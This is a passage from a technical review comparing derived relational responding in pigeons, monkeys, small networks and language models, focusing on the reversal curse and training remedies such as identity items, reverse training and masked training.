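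### Sharing a response without full equivalence

Animals do much better on a weaker test, which psychologists call acquired equivalence. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, gives an example with pigeons. The pigeons first learn to choose a large circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after either a green light or a horizontal line. They then learn to choose blue after red and white after green. After this, they tend to choose blue when they see the vertical line and white when they see the horizontal line, though they have had no training in either choice.

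Red and the vertical line had never been directly linked, but the pigeons had learned to make the same response to both. When they then learned a new response to red, they also made it to the line. The usual explanation is that pigeons come to code the two in the same way. For example, both may lead the pigeon to expect the large circle. If the pigeon has that expectation while learning to choose blue after red, it can link the expectation to choosing blue. The vertical line can later produce the same expectation, which leads the pigeon to choose blue. Every step runs in the trained direction, so a pigeon that fails every symmetry test could still transfer the new response.

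Reversal training can also test for equivalence. In 1988, Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees into two arbitrary sets and rewarded pigeons for pecking at the slides in one set only. He then repeatedly switched which set earned the reward. After many switches, the pigeons needed to see only a few slides after a new switch before they changed their responses to the rest. Critics objected that long practice with the same slides might have taught the pigeons to reverse each response separately.

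Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task*, tested this objection with two Japanese monkeys. Four of eight pictures predicted fruit juice and the other four predicted salt water, and the experimenters occasionally switched the outcomes without warning. The monkeys needed more than 200 sessions to become good at the task. By then, they always got the first picture after a switch wrong, but in about nine sessions out of ten they got the other seven right on the first try.

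The monkeys also adapted quickly with pictures they had first seen that day. Larger sets of up to 20 pictures took longer to learn, but the monkeys handled the switch about equally well. Hosokawa and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had grouped the pictures by outcome. The results with new pictures answer the objection about practice with familiar pictures, but the monkeys might also have learned a general rule, such as "after a surprise, expect the opposite from every picture". That rule would work for new pictures and for sets of any size, and the monkeys would not need to connect any picture with another.

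Jitsumori and colleagues used reversals to look for something closer to transitivity. They gave four pigeons training meant to connect patterns A with B, C with D, A with C, and B with D. They then tested two untrained connections, A with D and B with C. Two pigeons showed one of these connections, and none showed both.

A function can therefore spread among items that do not form an equivalence class. For the same reason, a language model that fails to reverse a link may still extend a behavior from one item to another if both items lead forward to the same thing.

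### Networks without a history

Researchers can control a neural network's entire training history, unlike a child's or a sea lion's, but it is hard to make the tests new to the network. Tovar and Westermann report that a network Barnes and Hampson built in 1993 seemed to derive relations, but that, according to a later analysis, the way its items were coded had partly trained those relations. Carrillo and colleagues identify a similar flaw in several early models, which gave each item a fixed place in the input. These models received the same numbers for a trained pair and its reverse, so they could not fail the symmetry test.

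Tovar and Torres-Chávez built a network that did derive transitive relations, but only after they had trained it on every relation within another class. The toddler and the sea lion had also worked through complete examples before they succeeded with new items.

Tovar and Westermann built symmetry into their own model by giving it one unit for each item and connections that work equally well in both directions. The learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time. After a correct response, the strength of the connection between two units changes from *W* to *W* + *βxy*, where *x* and *y* are the units' activity levels and *β* is the learning rate, with some further terms that keep it from growing without limit. Transitivity, unlike symmetry, emerges from this learning. When A1 activates B1 and B1 activates C1, A1 and C1 are active together, so a connection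 can form between them although they never appeared together.

The networks behind language models do not have this two-way wiring. *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents* (Carrillo and Betancort, 2024) tested small versions of two transformer designs, GPT and BERT. GPT processes each item using only the items before it, as most language models do, while BERT can use the whole sequence. Each network had about ten million weights and started untrained, so that earlier learning could not affect the result. The task was matching-to-sample with three choices and four classes of seven items.

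The experimenters arranged the trained links in a line (A to B, B to C and so on), from one item to all the others, or from all the others to one item. They also varied the wrong choices. In the "select-reject" condition, these came from the other classes, so a network could learn both what to choose and what to avoid. In the "select-only" condition, the wrong choices were dummy items that belonged to no class. Combining two designs, three arrangements and two kinds of wrong choice gave 12 simulations.

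The networks got more than 98 percent of the trained matches right in all 12 simulations. Both designs reached the 90 percent standard on derived relations only when the links ran in a line and the wrong choices came from other classes, and they failed in the other ten simulations. Even in the successful arrangement, GPT fell slightly short on some pairs involving the items at the ends of the line, A and G. A had never been a correct choice in training, and G had never been a sample. This resembles the pigeons' trouble with familiar items in unfamiliar roles.

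Carrillo and Betancort concluded that the networks had learned rules about what to choose and reject, and had not formed equivalence classes. The select-only results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the correct choice in that condition was always the only one that was not a dummy. A network could therefore score nearly 100 percent in training by avoiding dummies, without learning which items went together. If it did, it would have no trained links from which to derive new ones.

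The follow-up by Carrillo and colleagues compared three kinds of network with a simple associative program across 18 training conditions. The program stored a score for each pair of items. The score started near 0.5, rose to 1 if choosing the pair earned a reward, and fell to 0 if it did not. In a test, the program chose the pair with the highest score, so it preferred a new pair to one it had learned to reject.

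Only six of the 72 simulations reached 90 percent on any derived test, and three of those six were runs of the associative program. All six used wrong choices from throughout the other classes, which gave the learner many more pairs to reject than the usual procedure does. BERT was the only network to pass all three tests. It did so when the links ran in a line, scoring 99 percent on reflexivity, 97 on symmetry and 95 on transitivity. In the same condition, the associative program scored 88, 95 and 86. BERT did somewhat better than pure association, but each simulation ran only once, and BERT's success disappeared when the wrong choices followed the usual procedure.

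Under the usual procedure, when the links ran from many items to one, GPT scored 82 percent on symmetry but only 4 percent on both reflexivity and transitivity. The associative program did poorly in that condition, so rejection alone probably does not explain GPT's symmetry score. But a network that had formed classes should also have passed the other two tests.

People can form equivalence classes with all three arrangements of links, but they come to the laboratory with a long history of relating things, which these networks lacked. If relational frame theory is right, that history is what makes derivation possible. The simulations show that small transformers derive relations poorly from a few trained links alone. A language model differs from these networks because it has learned from an enormous body of text.

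### A reasoning system with relational practice

Robert Johansson has tried to supply such a history to the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program designed by Pei Wang that works by explicit inference. NARS stores statements about how things are related, along with the evidence for each. If a statement held in three of four observed cases, NARS gives it a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. The confidence rises toward 1 as cases accumulate.

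In *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, Johansson (2025) proposed a way for NARS to turn what it learns in matching tasks into statements about relations. NARS first trains directly on complete sets of relations, including the reversed and combined ones, and can form general rules from them. It then needs only a few links between new items to derive the rest. Johansson worked through one example of transfer of function through sameness and another of transformation of function through opposition.

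Johansson demonstrated derived relations in NARS only on paper, by showing what the system's inference rules allow, and left experimental tests for later. Johansson and Hammer (2026), in *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, place this work at the end of a series of studies with NARS. In one earlier study, the system grouped items that had led to the same consequences, and new learning about one item then transferred to others in its group, much as it does in pigeons. But NARS relies on built-in inference rules, so even a successful test of derived relations would not show that a language model could learn to do the same from text.

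### Relational problems for language models

The text used to train large language models contains many examples of words such as "same", "opposite" and "more". *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025) examined how well two Llama models from Meta and two GPT OSS models from OpenAI derive relations between meaningless words. OpenAI had trained the GPT OSS models to reason step by step before answering.

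The researchers wrote 1,364 problems and made ten versions of each with different nonwords. A typical problem might state that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is the opposite of LOM, and then ask whether COR is the same as LOM. Problems with one premise tested mutual entailment, and longer ones, with up to five relevant premises, tested combinatorial entailment. Some also included an irrelevant premise. The models had to answer yes or no, so guessing would get about 50 percent right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

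| Type of problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same and different | 70.6 | 83.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Same and opposite | 55.2 | 61.3 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| More than and less than | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Before and after | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Contains and is part of | 92.6 | 98.6 | 86.8 | 98.6 |
| Perspective (such as "here" and "there") | 86.7 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
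| Analogy | 47.3 | 55.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| Transformation of function | 69.0 | 82.1 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

The Llama models had the most trouble with long chains of sameness, difference and opposition. They solved nearly all of these problems with one premise but fell to about chance as premises were added, while the GPT OSS models lost only about ten percentage points. All four models handled chains of "more than" almost perfectly at every length. A likely reason for the difference is that the direction stays the same throughout a chain of "more than", whereas each "opposite" reverses the answer, so a model that fails to track the reversals performs at about chance. The Llama models also did worse on opposition when the correct answer was no, which may reflect a bias toward answering yes.

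The low scores on analogy are harder to interpret. In one example, the models were told that A is more than B and B is more than C, and had to judge whether A is related to B as B is related to C. The expected answer was yes, but A might exceed B by five and B exceed C by twenty, so answering no is defensible. Adults who took an earlier, much shorter test of this kind also did worst on analogies, scoring around 65 percent, compared with 80 to 90 percent on sameness, opposition, comparison and time.

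The problems on transformation of function gave a nonword a meaning, a price or a time. In one, AGU means "yes", BUR means the same as AGU, LOP means the opposite of BUR, and the question is whether LOP means "yes". The GPT OSS models solved almost all of these problems. The Llama models' errors occurred with sameness, difference and opposition, and became more common as premises were added, as in the ordinary problems. This suggests that they had trouble with following the chain of relations, not with changing the function at the end of it. When the researchers shuffled the premises, the larger Llama model's score on these problems fell from 82 to 73 percent, while both GPT OSS models still scored above 92 percent.

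The function in these problems was only a meaning that the models answered questions about. They did not have to behave differently toward a nonword because of its relation to another. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest a test closer to the human experiments. The experimenter would tell a model to respond "yes" to one nonword, tell it that a second nonword is the opposite of the first, and then present the second to see whether the model responds "no".

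Even in that test, the links and the function would be in the prompt, as they were in every problem in the battery. A model could therefore solve all 13,640 problems without being able to reverse any link stored in its weights.

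## Learning a link in one direction: the reversal curse

Symmetry is the easiest derived relation to test in a model's weights, because the test needs only one trained link and a question in the opposite direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *The Reversal Curse*, and the models failed almost completely. A second version, with instructions instead of facts, showed that the failure also affects how models behave.

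### Facts about invented people

The researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that the pairs could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One resulting fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They intended each description to fit only one person, so it should identify the name.

The facts came in three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, and in the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order it appeared in, making 3,600 training documents in total. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and asked about the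 first two groups in new wordings. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest version, with 175 billion weights.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

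A model could have a reverse link too weak to show in its answers. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name. They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes, and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. In 11 of them, the wrong name was slightly more probable on average.

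Even a model that only predicts text should have raised the probability of the correct name when the fact was reversed. Writers often vary the order of their sentences, so a text that states a fact in one order makes the other order more likely to appear somewhere too. It is therefore not enough to suggest that the model derived the reversed fact but didn't write it because it was trained to predict text rather than to state what follows from it.

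Relational frame theory attributes symmetry to practice with many examples in both directions. The third group of facts gave GPT-3 some of this practice, but 30 facts may have been too few. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, and showed it both directions of all but 200 of the facts. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored close to zero on the reverse of those 200, so practice in both directions was not enough to produce symmetry in this model.

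Other researchers have found the same failure in newer models. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that two Llama models scored 0 percent in reverse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on parents and children, people and their descriptions, and a collection of general facts. Qwen-3.5 4B scored between 81 and 100 percent in the trained direction and between 0 and 3 percent in reverse. The highest reverse score from any ordinary next-token model was 16 percent, by Llama-3.1 8B on one of the parent and child tests.

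Qwen-3.5 can reason before it answers, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. All the models in these 2026 experiments were also small. The 2026 measurements on leading models, described below, used facts the models already knew, so nobody controlled the order in which the models had learned them.

### Instructions that work in only one order

The experiment most relevant to dispositions used instructions. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 questions, each with a set answer. For example, the answer to "What was your favorite book as a child?" was "Charlotte's Web". They turned these pairs into two sets of training instructions that called for the same behavior. One set put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question").

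For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The remaining 100 pairs appeared only as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of three Llama-1 models on the two sets, then asked them the questions from those 100 pairs without repeating the instructions.

The models gave the required answer more than 80 percent of the time when the instructions had put the question first, but less than 7 percent of the time when the instructions had put the answer first. Further training on the answer-first set didn't improve accuracy, which fluctuated between 0 and 7 percent. The few correct answers were probably luck, since the answers were related in meaning to the questions and a model that gave any plausible answer from its training would sometimes be right.

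In the terms used for people, the question is an item and the required answer is its function. When the question appears, a model that has learned "question, then answer" can follow the link forward, but one that has learned "answer, then question" has to follow it backward. The celebrity experiment showed that a model may be unable to state a fact in reverse. Here, the models failed to follow the instructions in their training data, and the only difference was the order of the words.

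This result matters when researchers try to give a model a disposition by training it on descriptions of behavior. If it extends to such descriptions, "When users ask for medical advice, the assistant recommends a doctor" will be much more likely to affect how the model responds to requests for medical advice than "The assistant recommends a doctor when users ask for medical advice", even though the two sentences seem interchangeable. Experimenters who used only the second kind of sentence might find no change in behavior and wrongly conclude that models cannot acquire dispositions from descriptions.

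However, giving one fixed answer to one question is a much narrower behavior than a disposition such as flattery, which can appear in many situations. A varied set of documents about flattery would probably mention the situation first in some sentences and the behavior first in others, so the model would learn links in both directions. The experiment shows that direction matters for learning a disposition from a description. But it tested each behavior on the same question that the instructions had mentioned, so it did not test whether a disposition spreads from one item to another.

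### The same facts in the prompt

Models have little trouble with reversal when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 one of the celebrity facts, along with three worked examples of reversal, and asked for it in the other order. All four model sizes scored 100 percent, except that the smallest scored 97 percent on facts with the description first. Even a model with 350 million weights could infer from "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The failure after fine-tuning therefore cannot be due to a general inability to understand such sentences.

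That comparison was not quite even, because the prompt contained only the fact the model needed, while fine-tuning had covered all the facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a fairer comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on the celebrity facts or put the entire training set in its prompt. They then gave it a description and checked which of four names it gave the highest probability. The model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

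The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so something was biasing it against the correct names. It consistently favored names that had followed a description in training. The correct names had only appeared before their descriptions, so the model had never been trained to produce them as answers. A score near zero can therefore reflect a strong bias toward names the model was trained to produce, as well as a missing reverse link.

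The advantage of the prompt was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", perhaps because the unfamiliar words made it harder to reason over a long prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone can produce some reversal when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. They wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words for them with nonsense words. After training on these articles, the model reversed facts more often than chance, though not as well as when it had articles in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the model may use other facts to make the reverse connection indirectly. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to go directly from eagles to birds, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it could go from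 eagles to wings and then to birds.

Such a detour uses only forward links and involves no symmetry. Most things a model learned about in pretraining have many such connections, so a single missing reverse link may matter less for them than for an invented celebrity about whom the model has learned only one fact.

### Facts that models already know

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded for 79 percent of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents. It named the celebrity for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name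 Tom Cruise as her son.

The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the celebrity experiment because the researchers could not check or control what GPT-4's training data contained. Texts about famous people probably mention the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse.

The two percentages also cannot be compared directly, because the 79 percent is of all the parents and the 33 percent is only of those GPT-4 had already named correctly. The second question may be harder for reasons unrelated to direction. "Tom Cruise" almost always refers to one person, but a name such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer could belong to several people, most of whom have no famous children, so a person who knew both names might find the second question harder too.

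Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could have made it less likely to answer. The researchers therefore tested Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

More recent models show a smaller difference. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact had a direct question, which asked for the item the article mentioned second, and a reverse question, which asked for the item it mentioned first. They counted only facts that a model could supply when given the preceding part of the article, to exclude those it had never learned.

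Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones correctly. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. The researchers' selection of facts may have favored the direct questions, because the direct question has the same answer as the article-completion task. But the reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included all the facts.

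GPT-5 could have learned many of the facts in Wikipedia in both directions, because other pages may state them in the opposite order. These results therefore do not show that GPT-5 is better than older models at deriving reversed facts. A controlled experiment would have to train it on new facts in one direction only, as the experiments with smaller models did.

### Which relations should reverse

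Some sentences of the form "A is B", such as "Rex is a dog", can't be turned around. Lv and colleagues define the reversal curse in terms of a relation *R* and its inverse, *R*⁻¹. A model that has learned *a R b* should be able to answer questions about *b R*⁻¹ *a*. If *R* is "is the mother of", then *R*⁻¹ is "is a child of". Swapping only the names would give the false statement that Tom Cruise is the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of inappropriate reversal "over-reversal". A model that did this with every sentence might do well on a careless test of symmetry, but it would make many false statements.

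Even a valid inverse may have more than one correct answer. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" is a poor reverse question because the festival may have premiered several films, so they added the name of the director, Paola Cortellesi. One of their checks removed the 31.5 percent of facts whose direct and reverse questions did not form a valid pair or were too easy.

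The same caution applies to behavior. Suppose a model learns to answer in rhyme when someone asks about the invented town of Orlune. There is no reason for it to mention Orlune when someone asks for a rhyme, because a link from an item to its function need not work in reverse, although a link between two names for the same town must. This problem did not arise in the experiment with instructions because the two wordings had the same meaning.

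### Recognizing a reversed fact

Models can often pick out a reversed fact from a list even when they cannot produce it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on facts about invented celebrities, then asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the range of scores across the six models. For open questions, the score measures how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's response. For multiple-choice questions, it is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25.

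| Question | Facts trained with the name first | Facts trained with the description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open: give the description | 92–97 | 5–11 |
| Open: give the name | 0–4 | 85–94 |
| Multiple choice: pick the description | 65–75 | 24–28 |
| Multiple choice: pick the name | 65–78 | 22–31 |

The open questions showed the usual reversal curse. With multiple-choice questions, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the training sentences and little on the direction of the question. The models were right about 70 percent of the time in both directions when training had put the name first, but did little better than guessing when it had put the description first. This was true even when they had to pick the right name for a description, although they could supply the name almost perfectly when given no options.

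Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they prompted four of the models to write the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, between 70 and 100 percent of the facts began with a name. A model trained with the name first can recall a description from each name in the question or the options and check whether it fits. A model trained with the description first can't recall the description from the name. One such model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but when given four names as options, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him.

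The models could not simply have been choosing names and descriptions that had appeared together in training. If they had been, they should have done well on both groups of facts, because the names and descriptions had appeared together in both.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that A and B are equivalent, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. Calderon and colleagues similarly argue, from tests on Wikipedia facts, that models must have stored the association in both directions. In their multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

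But a model does not need a reverse link to pass such a test. The options include the correct answer, so the model can follow the trained link forward from each option until it finds a match. This explanation fits the results from Lin and colleagues particularly well, because the models succeeded only when names led forward to descriptions. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor test of symmetry, though they can show that a model has learned a fact.

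Forward links might also explain part of the improvement from reasoning. A model looking for a name can write down several candidates and check what it knows about each. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. Checking candidates would produce a similar difference, because it works only if the model has stored the fact in at least one direction.

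A test of transfer therefore has to control which items appear in the prompt and whether the model can reason before it answers. For example, suppose researchers have trained a model to rhyme about Tavik. If a test question about Orlune also mentions Tavik, the model may rhyme without having reversed the link.

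## Why the reverse link is missing and what supplies it

Next-token training does not teach the reverse link directly, but models correctly answer many questions that never appeared in their training, so the lack of direct training alone does not explain why they fail to derive the link. A mathematical analysis of a very small model offers an explanation and suggests a remedy, and researchers have tried several other remedies. A remedy may lead a model to derive the reverse link, or it may just train that link separately.

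### A model with one layer

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer. The model takes a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another name, such as "Bob". It is trained to name the husbands of several women, then tested on naming those men's wives.

What this model learns fits into one table of numbers, or matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each output. The number in row *y* and column *s*, written *W*[*y*, *s*], is the support that input *s* gives to output *y*. Ma and colleagues fixed the model's attention so that the name and the relation always count equally. After name *s* and relation *r*, the score of output *y* is therefore

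½ *W*[*y*, *s*] + ½ *W*[*y*, *r*].

Such a score is called a logit. The model turns logits into probabilities, and the output with the highest logit is the most probable. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the margin is positive for every wrong answer, the model answers correctly. A margin of zero means that the right answer and that wrong answer are tied.

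Many different matrices would answer all the training questions correctly but give different answers to new ones. Ma and colleagues used an earlier theorem to identify which kind of matrix training favors. In their model, *W* is the product of two smaller sets of weights. As training adjusts these weights in small steps, the proportions among the numbers in *W* tend toward those of a matrix that has the smallest nuclear norm possible while keeping every training margin at 1 or more.

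The nuclear norm measures how much a matrix has to store. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each connecting one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength, and the nuclear norm is the total of these strengths. Among matrices whose entries have the same overall size, it is lower when several inputs share a pattern than when each input needs its own.

### Why forward training leaves a tie

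An example with one couple, *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob, shows how this affects the reverse link. The part of the matrix that concerns names then has only four numbers:

| | Forward training: input *a* | Forward training: input *b* | With identity items: input *a* | With identity items: input *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output *a* | 0 | *x* | 1 | *x* |
| Output *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forward training requires Alice's name to support Bob's, so the number for input *a* and output *b* is 1. The reverse link is *x*, the support that Bob's name gives to Alice's. No training question depends on *x*, so only the nuclear norm determines its value.

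The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is √(*S* + 2|*D*|), where *S* is the sum of its squared entries and *D* is its determinant (the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two). For forward training, this gives √(1 + *x*² + 2|*x*|) = 1 + |*x*|. The norm is smallest when *x* is zero, so the reverse link stays empty.

Ma and colleagues proved the corresponding result for two or more couples, provided the minimization has a single solution. When the model receives a man's name and the relation "wife", all the women's names get the same logit. The solution in their proof favors women's names over men's, so the model has learned what kind of answer to give but not which woman to name.

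### What identity items change

The proposed remedy is to add training items that lead from each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These identity items contain no information about who is married to whom. In the example, they set two more numbers to 1, as the right half of the table shows. The nuclear norm becomes √(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|), and its smallest value is no longer at zero:

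| Value of *x* | Norm after forward training | Norm with identity items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With identity items, the norm is lowest when *x* is 1, which fills in the reverse link. This makes the matrix simpler because the columns for Alice and Bob are then the same, so a single pattern can represent both.

This example simplifies the theorem's constraints by setting the trained numbers to exactly 1 and the untrained ones to 0, whereas the theorem requires only that the margins be at least 1. It also leaves out the columns for relations and has only one couple, so there is no wrong wife to choose. The full theorem covers two or more couples. Again assuming a single solution, it shows that with identity items, the right wife gets a higher logit than every other name. A one-layer model trained on ten couples behaved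 as both theorems predicted.

In the full model, the relation has to rule out the answer that Bob is his own wife, because when *x* is 1, Bob's name supports "Bob" as strongly as "Alice". Ma and colleagues represented "wife" by the exact negative of the numbers for "husband", reasoning that trained models often represent related words in roughly this way. Because "husband" favors men's names, "wife" then favors women's. The proof therefore assumes that the model already treats the two relations as opposites, and shows how the model can apply this to a particular couple.

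Identity items also resemble the identity trials that helped some pigeons pass symmetry tests. In those trials, a picture followed by itself counted as a match.

### The identity sentences that worked

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 100 randomly matched couples. After forward training alone, the model answered none of the reverse questions correctly. When the training also included identity items, it answered nearly 50 percent correctly. A similar test with parents and children gave about the same result.

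However, sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not produce this improvement. When Ma and colleagues used the plain sentences, the model never learned the reverse links. Asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60 percent of the time. The successful version used different wording:

| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, six copies | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
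| Training | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Training | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

The second training question comes close to stating the reverse fact, since replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" turns it into the test question. Every couple in the test had a training question of this kind, so the model had practiced giving each wife's name as the answer to a question about a wife. But the question never mentions Bob, and its answer would be the same whoever Alice's husband was. The model still had to connect the description "Alice's husband" with the name "Bob".

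It could do so without reversing anything, through the kind of acquired equivalence that pigeons show. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the answer "Bob". Training also teaches a further response to "Alice's husband", giving "Alice" as the wife, and in the test that response appears after "Bob".

The result also depended heavily on details of the setup. The model could answer the second training question by copying the name that appeared in it, and it learned this shortcut long before it learned any reverse links. Repeating the forward facts helped it give correct answers instead. Nearly all the reverse answers were right when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10 percent were right for three-token names. Accuracy also ranged from 12 percent at the lowest value of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, to 55 percent at the best value. The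 researchers had searched for good settings, so about 50 percent is closer to the best result than to a typical one.

### Training on text in both directions

A more direct remedy is to reverse the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backward. The backward copy keeps the original word order within names or short stretches of text. "Tavik is the old name of Orlune" might become "Orlune of name old the is Tavik".

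Reversing the order of random stretches of up to 25 tokens in the training text raised Llama-2 7B's scores on reverse questions about invented celebrities. The score rose from 0 to 99 percent for facts learned with the name first, and from 4 to 70 percent for facts learned with the description first. Reversing the order of single words hardly helped, because it also reversed the words within each name and description.

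In the backward copy, "Tavik" comes after "Orlune", so ordinary next-token training teaches the link from Orlune to Tavik. The model still has to apply what it learned from backward text to normal English, but it does not have to derive the reverse link. In a separate test with invented symbols, Golovneva and colleagues trained a model in the standard way on all the forward facts and half of the reverse ones. It got none of the remaining reverse facts right.

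Reverse training may also help at a larger scale. The team pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity given a parent's name. With ten attempts per question, the best reverse-trained model answered 10.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 3.9 percent for a standard model trained with the same amount of computing. The reverse-trained model's score was still low, but it was trained on half as much original text as the standard model.

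### Hiding the source

Masked training hides some of the words in a text, which can stay in its original order, and trains the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two versions. In one, a model similar to BERT could see the words on both sides of each gap. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model read a copy of the text with gaps and learned to predict the complete text that followed. In the table below, "source" means the item that came first in the training sentence, which is also the answer to the reverse question.

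| Facts | Filling gaps with both sides visible | Gapped copy, then full text | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that seeing the words on both sides was not enough unless the model also had to predict the source. When training hides "Tavik" in "Tavik is the old name of Orlune", the model is trained to go from Orlune to Tavik. In the one-couple example, this would train *x* directly.

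Coda-Forno and colleagues also hid the source and the relation but never the target, the item at the end of the sentence. The BERT-like model failed to produce the target even in the forward direction. It had seen the target in every training example but had never had to predict it. The untrained transformers in the matching-to-sample experiments had a similar problem with items that had appeared only as samples or only as choices.

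Masked training does require some transfer, because the reverse question has a different form from the training sentence. A model that has learned to fill the gap in "___ are more dangerous than glon" with "femp" has to give the same answer when the sentence starts with "glon are less dangerous than". The models could do this, and they never answered "femp" to the false frame "glon are more dangerous than", so they were not simply giving "femp" whenever they saw "glon".

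Jeon and colleagues explain this transfer with another one-layer model, a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in hidden words in any order. The model stores how strongly one word supports another separately from the words' positions, which affect only how much attention it pays to each word. Learning to fill a gap before "Orlune" therefore strengthens a connection that the model can also use when the gap comes after "Orlune".

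This explanation was tested by training one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The diffusion models got between 34 and 56 percent of the reverse questions right, and an ordinary next-token model got none. As expected, reverse accuracy also depended on how the diffusion model represented position. On ten-token sequences, it was 11.5 percent when position affected the stored information as well as the attention scores, 43.1 percent with the method most common in current models, and 99.8 percent with a method that only added a fixed adjustment for distance to the attention scores.

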